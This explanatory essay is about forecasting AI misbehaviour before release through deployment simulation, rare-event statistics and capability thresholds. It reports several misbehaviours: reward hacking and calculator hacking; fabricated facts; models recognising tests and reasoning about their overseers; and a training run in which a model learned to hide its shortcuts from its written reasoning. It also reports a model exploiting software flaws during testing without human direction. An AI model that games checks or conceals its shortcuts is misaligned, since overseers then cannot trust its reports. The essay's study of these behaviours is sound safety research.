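A simulated reply can differ from a real one for two reasons. The conversations may differ, because people wrote the openings while talking to the old model. Or the software may differ, because the simulation does not reproduce exactly how ChatGPT runs the model and its tools. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

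$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{measured rate}} = \frac{\text{rate on old openings}}{\text{rate on new openings}} \times \frac{\text{rate on new openings}}{\text{measured rate}}$$

The first fraction on the right is the error from the openings, and the second is the error from the software. These errors can partly cancel. If the old openings raise the rate by 50% and the software halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

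The software caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect reproduction of ChatGPT, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the programs that generated the simulated and the real replies, and they have since removed that difference. If they are right, forecasts for later models should contain no more twentyfold errors.

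The simulation also cannot show how users would react to the new model over a long conversation, because it regenerates only a single reply. The small error from the openings suggests that this effect was not large. GPT-5.4's own openings include its earlier replies and people's reactions to them, so a large effect should have increased that error. But the launches were only months apart and the products were similar. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work for a model that lets people do something entirely new.

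The measured rate also varies over time, and for the typical behaviour it varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next. Hygienists found the same pattern in factories, where exposure varied more between one worker's shifts than between workers. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have taken their openings from the most recent weeks rather than the whole life of the old model.

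Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could delete real files during the test. The team therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used the company's programming tool Codex. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from the same tools and read-only network services. A third model tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sessions simulated with all the aids evidently looked realistic to another model, but that is an easier standard to meet than forecasting accurately.

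### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which would make any forecast based on the result unreliable. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or a test. They also searched its written reasoning for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how the model is overseen or scored.

| Source of the transcript | Classed as a test | Metagaming |
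|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as questions phrased like an exam. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with homework. Judging by the last row, the two columns measure quite different things. GPT-5.2 nearly always identified a competition problem as a test when asked, but it seldom reasoned about its overseers while solving one.

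The similar figures in the first two rows are good evidence that simulation avoids the cues found in conventional tests. They don't prove that a model could never tell a simulated conversation from a real one, because the two 5% groups might contain different kinds of conversation. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter asked whether the situations that make a model suspect a test are also the ones that matter most for safety. A reply named unexpected tool failures as one trigger. A low average is not very reassuring if suspicion is concentrated in the few conversations where a model might do real damage.

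Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations, contrary to the common worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse.

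A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, perhaps because the model misunderstands the test's purpose. If the model guesses the purpose correctly, it could look safer than it is. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations. To find out whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to weight benchmark failures. Its users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

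In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within about 11-fold of the measured rate. This precision is enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but seldom enough to show whether an update made a model worse. In the test, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at roughly its real rate, even though the public conversations predated the model.

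Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks than for the rest, presumably because of a few extreme misses. These six behaviours hardly occur in WildChat. Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for presenting uncertain information as certain.

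Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For 11 of these, they could compare the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations meant to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). Either everyday failures may be a good guide to dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures. Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know which explanation is right.

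The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll admit that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Switching judges hardly changed the ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

### What the forecasts count

These comparisons show that prompts taken from real use can still forecast poorly when selected for difficulty. OpenAI collected the difficult prompts itself, so the results do not show how well a public benchmark such as AILuminate would predict the same rates. OpenAI presents simulation as a supplement to tests with difficult prompts. Its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and developers still need to know how a model behaves under attack.

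The same grader also produced both the forecast and the outcome, so the comparison tests whether OpenAI can predict the grader's count without testing whether that count is right. A grader that misses half the replies that reinforce a delusion will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will still look accurate. False alarms can also occur in both. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 50,000 would add 2 cases per 100,000, more than a third of the measured rate for delusions.

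A forecast that 32 of every 100,000 replies will encourage emotional reliance would help to estimate exposure before release. Even if it were perfectly accurate, it would not measure how many users became more dependent because of those replies.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

A measured rate can also improve because the model has stopped revealing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a small training run at Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without really doing it.

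Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during the run, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it discuss them less.

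If the suspicious features track the true number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving.

The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But several of OpenAI's graders depend on the same kind of written reasoning. "Fabricated facts", the most common behaviour measured in GPT-5.4, covers cases where the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If training taught a later model to leave this out of its reasoning, the measured rate would fall in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast would appear correct.

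## Rare, delayed and irreversible harms

Some failures, such as giving someone workable instructions for a weapon, are too rare for OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure but would still matter. Tests for failures that rare usually find none, and the developer has to decide how much reassurance that result gives.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has probability $p$ in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

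$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations of some kind without a disaster. After 100 operations with no deaths, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 3%.

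A developer therefore needs 30 million conversations without a failure to show that failures occur less than once in 10 million conversations. A perfect score on 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official English test, gives an upper bound of 1 in 4,000 on the failure rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, even the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled would have an 86% chance of containing no failures.

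A service with 100 million conversations a day handles 30 million in about seven hours, so after release, recognising failures is harder than collecting enough conversations. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the service would have ten failures a day. A grader that caught half of them and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless conversations would produce five correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms a day. Because the grader misses half the failures, the developer would also need 60 million conversations with no confirmed failure instead of 30 million.

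If the true rate is as high as the bound, $3/n$, we should expect about three failures in the next $n$ conversations. That may be tolerable for an insulting reply, but not for a failure that could kill thousands of people.

### How many miles without a death?

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the fleet would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

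That is the easiest of the three questions they asked:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

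The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Assessing injury rates takes far fewer miles because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Waymo could show a lower rate of injury crashes after only 7 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the smallest figure for deaths, which assumes that no deaths occur. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

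The number of miles an automated fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety depends heavily on the test. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different criterion for fatal crashes and found that fleets in the United States and China needed only millions of miles. A fleet in Sweden needed 1.9 billion, because human drivers there already have so few fatal crashes. The human fatality rate also changes. In the United States it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that matched the 1994 rate could fail against the 2013 rate.

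Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling rides to the public. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in. Waymo collected most of its mileage while carrying passengers on public roads, so passengers and other road users shared the risk while the company gathered evidence about safety.

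### When the rule fails

The rule of three assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for failures. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards might turn up once in 10 million ordinary conversations, but an attacker can try thousands of variations and post the one that works. Software can automate the rewording, as in the preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Observing 30 million innocent conversations would not reveal how easily an attacker could find such a prompt.

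A record without failures also becomes less reliable as evidence when a new model is released, because the record comes from the previous model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that such changes make the standard engineering calculation of time between failures insufficient for AI. A pump follows fixed physics, while developers keep changing how a model behaves through further training and new releases. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10 billion conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would need 300 days without a failure, and its developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

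An earlier model's record is still useful for predicting familiar behaviours. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, the assumption that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's was about as accurate as the simulation. That comparison covered only behaviours that both models already showed.

### Four harms that deployment data miss or find too late

Asbestos killed most of its victims decades after they breathed it, and a slow harm from AI would escape notice in the same way. Suppose heavy use of some product injures people after five years, and the number of users doubles every year. When the first group falls ill, it makes up only 1 in 32 of the people exposed. The other 31 started less than five years ago, so their injuries have yet to appear. Chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so the absence of proven harms that take ten years to appear is not evidence that there are none.

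Some victims never use the system. If someone has an AI model produce a sexual image of a classmate, the classmate is harmed, while the user may be pleased with the result. The developer's log, if there is one, contains the request for an image but doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. The log is even less informative for a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that such an email can be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is in the link, which the model is not given. One user may also send the email to thousands of people, so counting exposed users would greatly underestimate the number of people at risk.

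Any method based on prevalence can fail to detect misuse by a very small number of people. Suppose none of a chatbot's 800 million users has ever carried out a mass killing with its help. The upper bound on the rate is then about 1 in 270 million users, which still allows for three such users among the next 800 million. A random sample of conversations would almost certainly miss them, and Clio's size thresholds would remove them. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out such users either, because it measured what typical novices achieve.

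Finally, a new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could. We can't learn how people will use a model that can break into a bank's computers from years of harmless use of models that can't. Extending past trends in test results helps, but the trends keep changing. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that AI's abilities in cyberattacks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that two models then substantially exceeded the revised trend.

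### Control banding

Hygienists face a similar lack of evidence with the many substances that have no exposure limit. One answer is to choose precautions directly from a rough judgement of the risk, a method called control banding.

In the scheme published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the user places a substance in a hazard group according to the warnings on its label. The user then estimates exposure from the amount the job involves (grams, kilograms or tonnes) and how easily the substance becomes dust or vapour. The hazard group and exposure estimate together lead to one of four instructions: ventilate the room, extract the air at the source, enclose the process, or call in a specialist. A few grams of a mild irritant may need only an ordinary ventilated room. A substance that causes cancer or asthma requires a specialist whatever the quantity.

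Hygienists also use control banding for new nanomaterials, which may be more toxic than the same substance in bulk because their particles are so small. An exposure limit set for the bulk material may be too lax. Some schemes score an unknown property almost as severely as one known to be hazardous, so gaps in the data lead to stricter controls.

Control banding is weakest at the initial judgement of exposure, which hygienists often get wrong when they have no measurements. Even when the band is correct, nobody has shown that the precautions keep workers healthy. Control banding is a sensible way to begin work with an unfamiliar powder, but it doesn't replace studying the powder.

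Wisakanto and colleagues propose a comparable method for AI. Where data are missing, assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A band is easier to defend than a precise probability that nobody could calculate, though assessors could still choose the wrong band.

### Capability thresholds

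Several AI developers have safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can significantly help stronger teams, such as moderately funded groups with expert support, cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19.

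These thresholds work much like hazard groups. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Mythos Preview had crossed the lower threshold, but applied the matching safeguards anyway, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. A cautious hygienist treats an untested powder the same way. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. In one trial, neither the participants nor a model working as an agent produced a catastrophe plan that was free of critical flaws.

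The boundaries are vague, however. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading of the higher threshold, many models already give "significant help" by making people more productive, and says it will probably revise the wording. It also reports that Mythos Preview gets close to full marks on many objectively scored tests. The company therefore relies more on trends and on the opinions of its own staff, who have a stake in the result.

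Control banding also accounts for the quantity of the substance, whereas these thresholds depend almost entirely on what the model can do. A developer can still reduce exposure by limiting access to the model.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent recent case of holding back a model came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. The decision came after the model, during testing, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

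Some outsiders questioned whether the danger was real, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and had caused no catastrophe after its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that some of the scores in this comparison came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. It also found that several of the tests were too easy to separate the two models.

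Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale. Most of them measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. AISI's own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also showed a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

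The evidence about finding flaws came mostly from use of the model and was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. A count of flaws, like a count of incident reports, depends on effort as well as on what it is meant to measure. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too.

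The tests therefore gave clearer evidence of a new ability than early use did. They could not show how many attacks a general release would have caused, and this cannot be observed because access was restricted. The restriction was short-lived. In June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

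### Whether to act before anyone observes harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new AI without much evidence. In what it calls the evidence dilemma, early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared. For some risks, evidence soon became available. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 report discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition described real ones.

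Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, which would commit a government to much less than a ban would.

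Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, that a model's safety usually depends on where and how people use it, so examining the model alone can't establish whether it is safe. For example, a model that refused every request that might help a fraudster would have to refuse to write emails. They would put most defences at the point of attack, such as email filters, and use tests of dangerous abilities to give early warning to the people who run those defences. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of their points but argues that some safeguards belong in the model.

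In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs many kinds of defence. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, because such a policy relies on a single chokepoint and leaves no other defence if that fails.

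Neither early restriction nor resilience is a complete answer to slow harms. Those who want early action are right that waiting for the first cases would leave many people already exposed. But a test before release cannot reveal an injury that takes ten years to appear, so it is unclear what they should restrict. Resilient institutions could treat the injured but could not undo the exposure. The most useful step is probably to record people's use now so that researchers can follow them later, which applies the approach Casper and colleagues favour. This also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

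Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for victims who are not users, because an email filter protects people no matter which model or person wrote the message. The argument is weaker for sexual images, because removing a picture after classmates have seen it repairs little of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, even though it blocks some legitimate requests.

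The harm a few dangerous users can do depends on how fast defenders can act. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to think powerful hacking abilities can no longer be confined to benign users. If so, restricting one company's model only delays dangerous users' access. That delay still helps defenders who have thousands of flaws to repair, and Pérez-Cruz, in *A Mythos moment?*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that the costs of AI-assisted attack and defence may favour attackers. Defenders have fewer options against biological attacks, because human lungs can't be patched as software can.

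The case for acting on test results is strongest when a model has new abilities. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited an assessment that openly available models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least from automated detection of flaws. Two years later, Epoch AI thought that if Mythos-class abilities became widely available, defenders would probably have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The earlier assessment may have been right about the models of its day, but it could not cover abilities they lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for early warning of this kind of ability, and in April 2026 tests gave that warning before the public had used Mythos.
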